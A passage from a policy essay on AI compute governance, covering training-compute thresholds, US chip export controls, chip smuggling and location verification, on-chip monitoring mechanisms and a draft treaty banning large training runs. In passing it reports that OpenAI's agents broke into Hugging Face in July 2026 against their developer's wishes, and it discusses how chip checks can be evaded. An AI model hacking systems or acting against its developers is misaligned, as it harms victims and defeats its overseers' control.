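Legislators could try to satisfy both concerns by writing two thresholds into one law. The higher threshold would rise with the size of the largest training runs, and developers who crossed it would have to test models during training and control how their own staff use them. The lower threshold would fall as training became more efficient, and developers who crossed it would have to report the run, protect the weights and check whether the model helps with weapons or hacking. Biden's order already had a separate, lower threshold for biological models.

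The lower threshold would soon become impractical. At a sixfold yearly improvement, it would drop from 10^25 to 10^23 in about two and a half years. The law would then cover many of the academics and start-ups that Shavit wanted to protect, and officials would have far too many models to track.

Anthropic's disclosure exposed a different weakness in the rising threshold. Kumar and Manning tested a rule that sets the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. If the largest runs use about 10^27 FLOP, as Sacks says, that threshold would be 10^26 FLOP and would miss part of the frontier, including most of the Claude models released in 2026. Developers would also struggle to tell in advance whether the rule applied to them, since it depends on their rivals' training runs, which are usually secret.

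Testing what a model can do avoids having to guess its abilities from compute. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) describes Anthropic's proposal for pacing frontier AI development, which combines capability tests of finished models with measures of whether they can escape monitoring and how much they contribute to building new AI systems. Outside evaluators would have access to the laboratories' internal work.

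Such a test needs a token budget, and the two concerns again call for different ones. To assess misuse, testers should give the model about as many tokens as a criminal group could afford. To assess misalignment, they should give it as many as the developer gives its own agents, which may be far more. A fairly easy solution, which AISI recommends, is to report a curve showing performance at every budget, so that people with either concern can read off the part they need. The main obstacle is the cost of the longest runs, which AISI hopes to reduce by predicting their results from cheaper runs.

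Officials would still have to decide whom to test. Epoch AI suggests regulating organisations instead of models, and Anthropic's proposal partly does this by singling out large developers. If a law covers every serious model that a handful of big companies train, it hardly matters whether the threshold is 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. This approach would suit someone who mainly fears the most capable systems, because those companies build nearly all of them. But it leaves out a small company that trains a model good enough to help with a weapon and publishes the weights. Covering that company would take either a much lower compute threshold or a power, like the European Commission's, to designate individual models, and designating a model after its weights are public is too late.

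## United States export controls on AI chips

Export controls apply earlier than training-compute thresholds because they cover chips rather than models. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China under rules that depend on how fast a chip is, where it is going and who owns the company that will use it. These criteria don't depend on whether AI systems have goals, so the controls seem to support the indifference argument. However, knowing who owns a company helps predict who will use a system much more than how the system will behave, so the controls are much better suited to concerns about hostile users than about misaligned models.

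### How officials rate a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, rates each chip by its "total processing performance", or TPP. The formula appears in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's highest theoretical speed, in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The industry counts each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the chip's datasheet. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and multiplying by the bit length cancels much of that gain. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does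 one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, gives 8-bit speeds for two Nvidia chips in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). The H100 reaches 1,979 trillion operations per second, and the H20, a slower version that Nvidia designed to comply with the controls, reaches 296 trillion. So:

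H100: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

H20: 296 × 8 = 2,368

BIS also divides TPP by the area of the chip's processors in square millimetres to get the chip's "performance density". Without this measure, a designer could split one powerful chip into several small ones, each with a low TPP, and the buyer could link them together. The controls cover a data-centre chip if it fits any row of this table.

| Category | TPP | Performance density |
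|---|---|---|
| Higher (3A090.a) | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Higher (3A090.a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The H100's TPP is more than three times the threshold for the higher category. The H20's TPP of 2,368 is just over 1 per cent below the 2,400 threshold. To stay outside the table, the H20 also had to keep its density below 3.2, which at that TPP requires a large chip, with an area of more than 740 square millimetres.

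TPP does not measure how fast a chip can read from its memory, which often limits how quickly a model generates text. IFP reports in *The H20 Problem* that the H20 is about 20 per cent faster than the H100 at inference, although its TPP is less than a sixth as high. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 and therefore the same TPP, but its larger and faster memory lets it run some language models up to twice as fast, according to Nvidia. A buyer with many H20s would struggle to train a frontier model but could run one for a long time, and the UK's AI Security Institute found that agents can complete much longer hacking tasks when they have more inference compute.

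### From the first controls to the H200

The October 2022 rules stopped exports to China of any chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 chip (McGuire, *China's AI Chip Deficit*). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The revision set a presumption of denial for licences to export to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and a presumption of approval for the other listed destinations. The presumption of denial also applied to buyers in those other destinations if they or their ultimate parent companies had headquarters in an embargoed country. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Dubai thus faced the same presumption as its parent in Beijing.

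In January 2025, in the last days of Biden's presidency, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Framework. It would have extended chip licensing to the whole world, with different terms for different groups of countries. It also created a control on the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The aim was to keep advanced AI away from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that accepted security conditions, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

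The control on weights was the closest that American export rules came to regulating models. BIS understandably left out open-weight models, since there is little point in licensing the export of a file that anyone can download, but these are also the easiest models for a malicious user to obtain. By Kaplan's account, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, so the control would not have covered them either.

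The framework never took full effect. In May 2025, after industry and allied governments protested, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. BIS formally repealed most of it, including the control on weights, only in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

IFP urged BIS to block exports of the H20 chip because of its strength at inference. The Trump administration began requiring licenses for H20 exports in 2025, but said later that year that it would approve sales. Chinese regulators then banned imports of the chip. IFP interprets the ban as an effort to promote Chinese chips, whereas McGuire thinks it was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to obtain something better.

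On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has 6.7 times the H20's TPP. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed such sales case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, as Baker McKenzie explains in *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The H200 meets both conditions, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer B300 exceeds the TPP limit, at about 54,000. Chips sold to China under this policy must first pass through the United States, where the government collects a 25 per cent tariff.

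US export approvals led to few deliveries. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes licences that BIS granted between December 2025 and May 2026, but the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped". China also required import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. The United States reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. At the speed Meta achieved with Llama 3.1, 100,000 of these chips could perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

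Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

### The rules in December 2026

An interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts the previously legal practice of renting chips to Chinese companies that could not buy them. As Morrison Foerster explain, an exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a total TPP of more than 12 million to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Data centres already above this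 threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence, and BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

Twelve million TPP equals about 758 H100s. At Meta's speed, a customer just below that limit would need more than a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years for 10^26. A customer therefore needs a licence to rent enough chips to train a frontier model, but usually not to run a finished one. A server with eight H100s uses about 1 per cent of the limit.

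The new rule also restores the earlier list of countries to which exports need a licence. It adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because buyers there might pass chips on to China. Sales in these five countries to companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt, but the exporter must report them.

### What the government fears

In its fullest explanation of the controls, in 2023, BIS wrote that China wanted advanced chips to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies, and that AI models trained on them could help develop weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. In each case, people would be causing the harm. BIS also cited a law under which national security requires the United States to keep its lead in technology. McGuire similarly describes the purpose of the controls as maximising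 the American advantage in AI.

The stated reason has hardly changed since, even when the policy has. In *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), BIS said that selling the H200 to approved Chinese customers would strengthen national security. BIS announced the November rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), where "super intelligence" refers to ordinary AI chips and servers. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting round the shipping rules by renting access to chips.

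AI safety writers who support chip controls worry about other dangers. Hendrycks and colleagues worry mainly about terrorists, who are unlikely to train a frontier model but might steal or download one. MIRI's off switch would require governments to track chips inside the United States as well. Heim argues that denying chips may also stop a careless developer, but export controls could do this only if the developer is foreign.

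### The same model under a different owner

Suppose an American company and a Chinese company train identical models in Malaysia, each on 5,000 H100s. The American company uses its own data centre, while the Chinese company rents from a Malaysian firm. The American company can import its chips without a licence, but the Malaysian firm needs one to import its chips and, in effect, another to serve its Chinese customer. This distinction is sensible if the fear is that China's armed forces will use the model, but arbitrary if the fear is that training has given the model a goal nobody intended, because the same training would have given both models the same goal.

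The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI, an American company, so export controls could not have restrained them, however strictly BIS enforced the rules. The controls may even leave American developers with more chips. IFP notes that H200s compete with Nvidia's newer chips for the same memory and factory capacity, so when Nvidia makes fewer chips for China, it can make more for American laboratories.

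The controls reduce the risk that a Chinese laboratory will produce a misaligned system. This benefit would be large if Chinese developers were much less careful than American ones, or if the risk grew with the number of companies at the frontier. Even so, the controls would give someone who mainly fears misalignment only part of the protection they want, and the rest would have to come from domestic law.

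### A lead that could buy time

The more ambitious argument from misalignment is that export controls give American developers time to be careful. Developers take fewer precautions when a rival is close behind. If chip controls hold the rival back, the leader can spend longer on testing, or pause after an alarming result, and still stay ahead as long as the delay is shorter than its lead.

This works only if the leader uses the time for caution. IFP lists better American models, more American AI companies and more computing power for running agents as the benefits of a large compute advantage, but not extra time for safety work. It adds that if AI systems increasingly speed up AI research, having the most inference compute could be the key to staying ahead. People worried about recursive self-improvement would not find this reassuring, because they expect developers to lose control through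 that same process.

The American lead over China is also shared by several companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have access to advanced chips, and each can overtake another that slows down. The lead would provide extra time only if the American companies slowed down together, by agreement or because the law required it.

Some people who fear misalignment think the controls do harm. In their view, the controls give China strong reason to build its own chip industry and to treat AI as a contest it must not lose, which gives its developers less reason to be careful. The controls may also make China less willing to join an agreement on limiting AI, because American proposals for restraint could look like another way to hold it back. This matters most to groups like MIRI, which think only an international halt would be enough.

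Two points weaken the argument about racing. IFP expects China to pursue self-sufficiency in chips whatever the United States sells it, and Chinese chipmakers were already expanding with government subsidies when the H200 decision came. The argument about cooperation is harder to assess, because controls can sour relations but also give the United States something to offer. It used that leverage in December 2025, when it relaxed the rules on the H200 after a summit with Xi Jinping. The published terms were security conditions for the buyers and a 25 per cent payment to the US government. A negotiator who feared misalignment might have asked for limits on large training runs instead.

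On balance, the misuse case for the controls is stronger than the misalignment case. It depends only on some users being more dangerous than others, whereas the misalignment case depends on American developers holding a real lead and then giving some of it up.

### A large gap in chips and a small gap in models

China has much less computing power for AI than the United States. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest data centres, has about 7 per cent as much computing capacity as SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

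The gap in AI computing power between the United States and China is large according to broader estimates, though a comparison of two sites cannot measure it. McGuire forecast in December 2025 that Huawei would produce at most about 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even on generous assumptions about Huawei's output. IFP estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new AI computing power as China that year. It estimated that unlimited H200 sales could cut that ratio to less than seven, or in the worst case to little more than one. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has said repeatedly that lack of computing power is its biggest constraint.

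McGuire attributes Huawei's difficulties mainly to American and allied controls on chipmaking machines, which are separate from the controls on chips, and to the ban on using TSMC's factories. A government could therefore relax its controls on chip sales and still leave China unable to make enough chips of its own.

The gap in what models can do is far smaller. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. On these scores, China was therefore at most about three months behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In cybersecurity, which matters more for misuse, Epoch AI estimated the open-weight gap at six to seven months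 in October, a week before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. American laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released, so their true lead is probably longer.

The small gap between American and Chinese models shows that a large advantage in chips need not produce a long lead in capability. Gains in efficiency let Chinese developers do more with fewer chips. Some have rented chips abroad or bought smuggled ones, and officials have few ways to check where an exported chip is. Others have learned directly from American models. The small gap doesn't prove that the controls have failed, though, because nobody knows how long the lead would be without them.

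### Distillation

A developer distils a stronger model by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers, so the heavy computation that created the stronger model's abilities has already happened on someone else's chips. A Chinese company can do this to an American model without importing anything, because it needs only access to the model through an app or programming interface.

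On 8 September 2026, The Next Web reported that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in talks in July as a standard technique. Sources disagree about how much it helps. In a Reuters report from November, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, an unnamed American official said that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The official had an interest in emphasising distillation, because otherwise the export controls would seem to matter less than Washington hoped,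 and the other two sources had an interest in playing it down.

If the official is right, American developers give away part of their lead whenever they release a model. They could protect it by keeping their best models for internal use. That would help against foreign rivals, and perhaps against criminals. But it would also keep the most capable systems where outsiders can see them least, which is where Sastry and colleagues warned that a misaligned model might do the most harm.

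### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the decision to publish

Moonshot, one of the companies that the US agencies accused, removed material about cyberattacks from the data before training Kimi K3.1 Pro, as a precaution against misuse. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Moonshot released the model on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November.

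The previous Kimi model had scored 33 per cent. Without the precaution, the new one would have scored 57.5 percentage points higher, and the precaution reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Anyone who downloaded the weights in November therefore got a model that was much better at hacking than what Moonshot had offered before.

Export controls do not govern what a developer leaves out of the training data or whether it publishes the weights, the two decisions that someone worried about hackers would want to influence. BIS can make it harder for Moonshot to obtain chips, which may delay a model or make it weaker. Once the weights are public, users anywhere, including the United States, can run the model on unrestricted chips. The AI Diffusion Framework's former control on weights would not have helped either, because it covered only closed models.

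People who fear misalignment have some reason to welcome Moonshot's removal of dangerous material from its training data. OpenAI's agents needed hacking skills to break into Hugging Face, which they did before any release. Filtering the data limits what a model can do while its developer is still testing it, whereas withholding the weights protects only against outsiders. But the filtering changed the model's knowledge, not its tendencies, and a buyer with enough data on cyberattacks could try to teach it the missing skills.

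## Tracking where AI chips are and what they do

An export licence specifies where a chip may go, but officials have no dependable way to find out where it went. The proposed remedies are often discussed together, but some track where a chip is and others track what it is computing. Knowing a chip's location is enough to stop smugglers from passing it to a hostile user. Enforcing a limit on training also requires knowing what the chip is computing, which is harder to find out and reveals much more about its owner.

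### Smuggled chips

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) describes how senators pressed him about Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Nvidia stopped supplying the company in June 2025 after inspecting Megaspeed's data centres. Huang said Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to let the inspectors see some of the boxes there, but that he believed it had not diverted chips to China.

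AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites two press reports. The New York Times found a market vendor arranging a shipment in Shenzhen worth over $100 million. Bloomberg reported that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. If 8,000 chips ran as fast as the H100s that Meta used for Llama 3.1, they could perform 10^25 operations in about 36 days.

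CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from a Georgetown University research centre, says that chips are indisputably being diverted to China and other unauthorised countries, but that the volume is unknown. BIS, which enforces the export controls, has few people to follow shipments through many countries and companies, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a 2025 Reuters report that US authorities had hidden tracking devices in some high-risk shipments. A device in a crate can expose a particular smuggler but is of little use once someone has unpacked the chips.

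### Locating a chip by signal delay

The leading proposal measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its manufacturer built in, and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the random number stops anyone from preparing the answer in advance. If the round trip takes time t and the signal travels at speed v, the chip's distance d from the landmark is limited by:

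d ≤ v × t / 2

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. A 10-millisecond round trip allows 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. If the landmark is in Singapore, the chip can't be in mainland China, since even the southern island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km away. Radio signals cover nearly 300 km per millisecond, but that would extend the limit only to 1,500 km.

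The result is an upper limit on the chip's distance. The chip is usually closer, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. Someone can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer, because no signal travels faster than light. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is where it should be, while a slow one is only a reason to investigate. Near a border, the landmark has to be close to the chip. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a server there would need a reply within about a millisecond to rule out China. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

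IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* finds the method much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and recommends combining it with a central register of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites Brass and Aarne's estimate that the several dozen landmark servers needed would cost less than $1 million over several years. CSET expects a "feasible but non-trivial" cost, perhaps partly because its preferred system also includes physical inspections.

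Inspectors would still be necessary because a chip that stops responding may be broken, switched off or smuggled. CSET thinks that location checks would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that their shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends that a single body track where each chip should be, even after resale, and that a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

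### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would require advanced chips to have security mechanisms, such as regular location checks, before export, and would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that Commerce could choose "periodic" on-site audits instead of signal checks. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that a smuggler could move chips before a scheduled audit, and that nuclear inspectors avoid this by arriving at short notice. The objection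 is sound, but Commerce could meet it by making the audits unpredictable.

The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval needed, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, as Faisal (2026) notes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Scott had not previously signalled support for the three bills, according to the Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). One of the other bills would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, and the other would restrict exports of chipmaking machines.

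In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

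Nvidia's later conduct makes his account more believable. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software estimates chips' locations from server data and signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia says the software already covers over 100,000 data-centre chips and that the number is growing. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

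Nvidia describes the program as a way for customers to verify their chips' locations for BIS audits. An honest customer can use it to prove compliance, but a customer hiding hardware from inspectors has a strong incentive to interfere with it. CSET's proposal for an independent operator would address part of this problem.

### Records of what chips compute

Inspectors who want to enforce a limit on training need to know what the chips did, wherever they are. Yo Shavit proposed a method in 2023, which Ansari summarises. Together with the earlier work on proof of learning that it builds on, it works roughly as follows:

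1. Software built into each chip occasionally takes a snapshot of the model's weights and computes a hash, a short code that changes if any of the weights change. The chip stores the hash or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust.
2. Inspectors collect the records from a random sample of chips.
3. The developer supplies a transcript of its training runs, which has to account for the hashes.
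4. The inspectors repeat selected stretches of the training and check that they get matching results.

The hashes do not reveal the weights, but repeating the training exposes valuable secrets. Shavit considered zero-knowledge proofs, which can prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, but found them too inefficient for training runs this large. He suggested instead that both sides agree on a neutral group of computers to run the checks.

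Sampling keeps the work manageable. If a hidden training run uses a share f of the chips and inspectors examine n chips at random, the chance that they miss it altogether is:

(1 − f)^n

If a training run uses 1,000 of a country's 100,000 chips, or 1 per cent, a sample of 300 chips will miss it about 5 per cent of the time. The same sample size would work almost equally well for a million chips if the run used 10,000 of them. But the calculation assumes that inspectors can draw from a complete list of chips and that each chip's records are intact. Smuggled chips would not be on the list, so location checks and registers also matter to people who want to limit training.

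Shavit left the design of secure and efficient checking protocols to future work. Ansari judges that existing protocols rely on rules of thumb, and that nobody has proved them secure or built a version that can handle a frontier training run.

### Chips that enforce rules themselves

Later designs would stop a chip from computing without permission, instead of only recording its work. James Petrie proposed spreading thousands of small security circuits across a chip, each controlling a piece of logic that the chip needs to function. Each circuit would have an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes, and would stop its part of the chip when the allowance ran out. A regulator could renew the allowance with a signed digital licence. For example, an H100 with an allowance of 10^21 operations would run for about 29 days at the speed Meta achieved. The circuits would take up little space, since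 10,000 of them, at 40,000 transistors each, would amount to 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion transistors.

Petrie and colleagues also designed a separate "guarantee processor", which would sit with the AI chip inside a protective case and monitor everything that enters or leaves it. It could record the amount of computation and hashes of the training data, and erase its secret keys if someone opened the case. They are confident some version is feasible but admit early versions may be less secure.

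Counting operations would not be enough to enforce a limit on training. A thousand chips serving a popular chatbot may perform as many operations as a thousand training a new model, so a limit on the total would apply to both. An inspector would also have to work out which chips took part in the same training run and avoid counting any operation twice.

### Which mechanisms are ready

Ansari, an engineer at the University of Chester, reviewed proposals from 2022 to 2026 and sorted them into 20 mechanisms. He rated each on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Some have more than one rating because their simpler versions are closer to deployment. The table covers the mechanisms most relevant here.

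| Mechanism | What it offers | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | A direct look at chips and buildings | Currently deployable |
| Cloud companies' billing records | How many chips a customer used, and for how long | Currently deployable |
| Power monitoring | Signs of a large computing site | Currently deployable for rough detection |
| Automatic classification of workloads | An estimate of whether a job is AI training | Currently deployable if the customer cooperates |
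| Location by signal delay | A limit on how far a chip is from a server | Near-term |
| Chip register | A history of each chip's owners and locations | Near-term |
| Tamper-resistant counting on the chip | The number of operations performed | Requires research and development |
| Shavit's training records | Evidence of which training runs took place | Requires research and development |
| Off-switches in the chip | A way to stop unauthorised computing | Requires research and development |
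| Joint approval by several governments | No large run without every party's digital signature | Speculative |

These are one engineer's readings of published work, not test results, and companies or intelligence agencies may have made progress in secret. The readings still fit what Nvidia has done. Nvidia already offers location software. Its protected computing mode could help a developer prove what a chip has run, but it did not yet work across many chips at once when the studies Ansari reviewed appeared.

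Workload classification is less advanced than it looks. In one study, software identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. If it misjudged 5 per cent of jobs of every kind, and 100 of 10,000 jobs were AI training, it would correctly flag 95 of them but also wrongly flag 495 others, so about five in six alarms would be false. Researchers have not systematically tested how well classification works when a customer disguises the job.

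The time available to build these mechanisms into chips is also short. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need between 18 months and 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, which would then take another 4 years to become widespread. A programme that began at the start of 2027 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Governments can impose such designs only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips and large training runs still need big data centres. Ansari thinks those conditions could end as early as about 2032 or last until about 2036. On his pessimistic date, even a programme begun in 2027 would finish slightly too late.

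Ansari argues that protection against tampering need only make defeating it more expensive than complying for ordinary companies and criminal groups, and ensure that an attack by a government leaves traces for inspectors to find. Governments can physically alter individual chips, but altering thousands would be very expensive. Ansari is more worried that a government might plant a weakness during manufacture, which would affect every chip in a production run.

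### What each concern needs to know

If the Chip Security Act were in force and every exported chip reported on time from a permitted country, people who fear smuggling to China's armed forces would be largely satisfied. Those who want to limit training because of misalignment would still learn very little, because a chip's location does not show what it is used for. The Act would also not cover most of the chips that worry them, since it applies to exports and many leading developers train their models in the United States.

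Tracking location also leaves a gap for people who fear misuse, because it doesn't show who is using a chip or what for. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* notes that a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. At the December hearing, Scott complained of Chinese developers using chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips may be exactly where their licences require. Officials could close much of this gap by making cloud companies check who their customers are, a measure Ansari rates as near-term, and they wouldn't need to know what the customers were computing.

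A cap on training, by contrast, requires some knowledge of workloads, as would most proposed treaties. Knowing who the developer is doesn't help, because a careful company with a good reputation can exceed a cap as easily as any other. Even good records could establish only how large a training run was, and people who fear misalignment also want to know what the resulting system will do. The records would also miss a finished model that acts against its developer's wishes, as OpenAI's agents did in July, since Ansari found almost no work on hardware checks for inference.

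### Privacy, security and state power

The privacy objection to checking a chip's location is much weaker than the objection to checking its workloads. A location check reveals to the landmark which chip answered and roughly where it is. CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying counterpart of the Center for AI Safety, argues that such checks do not enable government surveillance, and this seems right if the chip sends nothing else. Workload checks can expose a company's methods, its training data or a customer's private business. Hashes and protected computing reduce this exposure, but Ansari thinks perfect privacy and perfect verification are incompatible.

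Any security feature can have flaws, and researchers have repeatedly found them in the protected areas of ordinary processors. An attacker who defeated a location check could hide a chip, but one who took over an off-switch could shut down a data centre, which is a good reason to keep the two functions separate. The mechanisms that CSIS lists in the original Chip Security Act only check and authenticate chips, so an official can support them and still oppose off-switches.

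A foreign buyer may find that distinction hard to trust. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports that China condemned the plan to put the three chip bills in the defence bill. Chinese officials would also worry about the security of a chip that must respond to an American server, because they could not easily confirm that it does nothing else. Petrie and colleagues recommend making the security circuits in their design open-source so that outsiders can examine the logic. That would help, but the buyer would still have to trust that the factory had built the published design.

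Remote shutdown raises the most serious fear of abuse. Ansari warns that it would give a few chip-producing countries, above all the United States, power over everyone who depends on their chips. A government might threaten to disable an ally's computers during a trade dispute. Sastry and colleagues note that oppressive officials could misuse even a register of chips at home. Petrie and colleagues propose requiring approval from all or most of a group of governments before certain operations could go ahead. This would make abuse by one state harder, but nobody has worked out which governments would belong or what would happen if one failed to respond. Inspection does not have to come with a power to disable. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites with its members' consent and cannot switch off a reactor.

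CSIS asks whether built-in controls would damage trust in American technology. CAIS Action Fund expects the opposite, because BIS could safely approve more exports if it knew where the chips were. Either could turn out to be right, depending on whether officials relax other restrictions in return. Congress was not offering to do so in December 2026, when it paired the Chip Security Act with a ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China. CAIS Action Fund's sister organisation is best known for warning that AI could cause human extinction, but the fund defends the bill mainly as a way to keep America's lead in AI. The bill can be defended without any argument about misalignment, which it would do little to address.

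## Proposals for an international ban on large training runs

Chip registers, inspectors and records of what chips compute could all help enforce a much stricter rule than any now in force. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP worldwide. That is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) also proposes counting operations and controlling chips, but would use these measures to license frontier developers and share the benefits of their work among participating states.

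### What the draft treaty would ban

Under the draft, anyone could train a model with up to 10^22 FLOP without asking permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute before starting. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities or behaviour.

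The treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. It would also ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train a finished model, including any model that existed before the treaty. The technical body could make exceptions, even above the 10^24 FLOP limit, for purposes such as safety testing, self-driving cars and medical technology.

Many existing models exceed the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B took 38 times that much compute, and Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by the middle of 2025. People could keep running these models. Scher and colleagues set the limit a little below the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, to leave a margin for better algorithms. They call their numbers best guesses.

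The rules in the draft's fifteen articles don't depend on an AI system's goals. The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, whether or not it would ever try. It does have a rule about human intentions, under which officials would assume that anyone who broke the training limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence.

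### What the limit on clusters does

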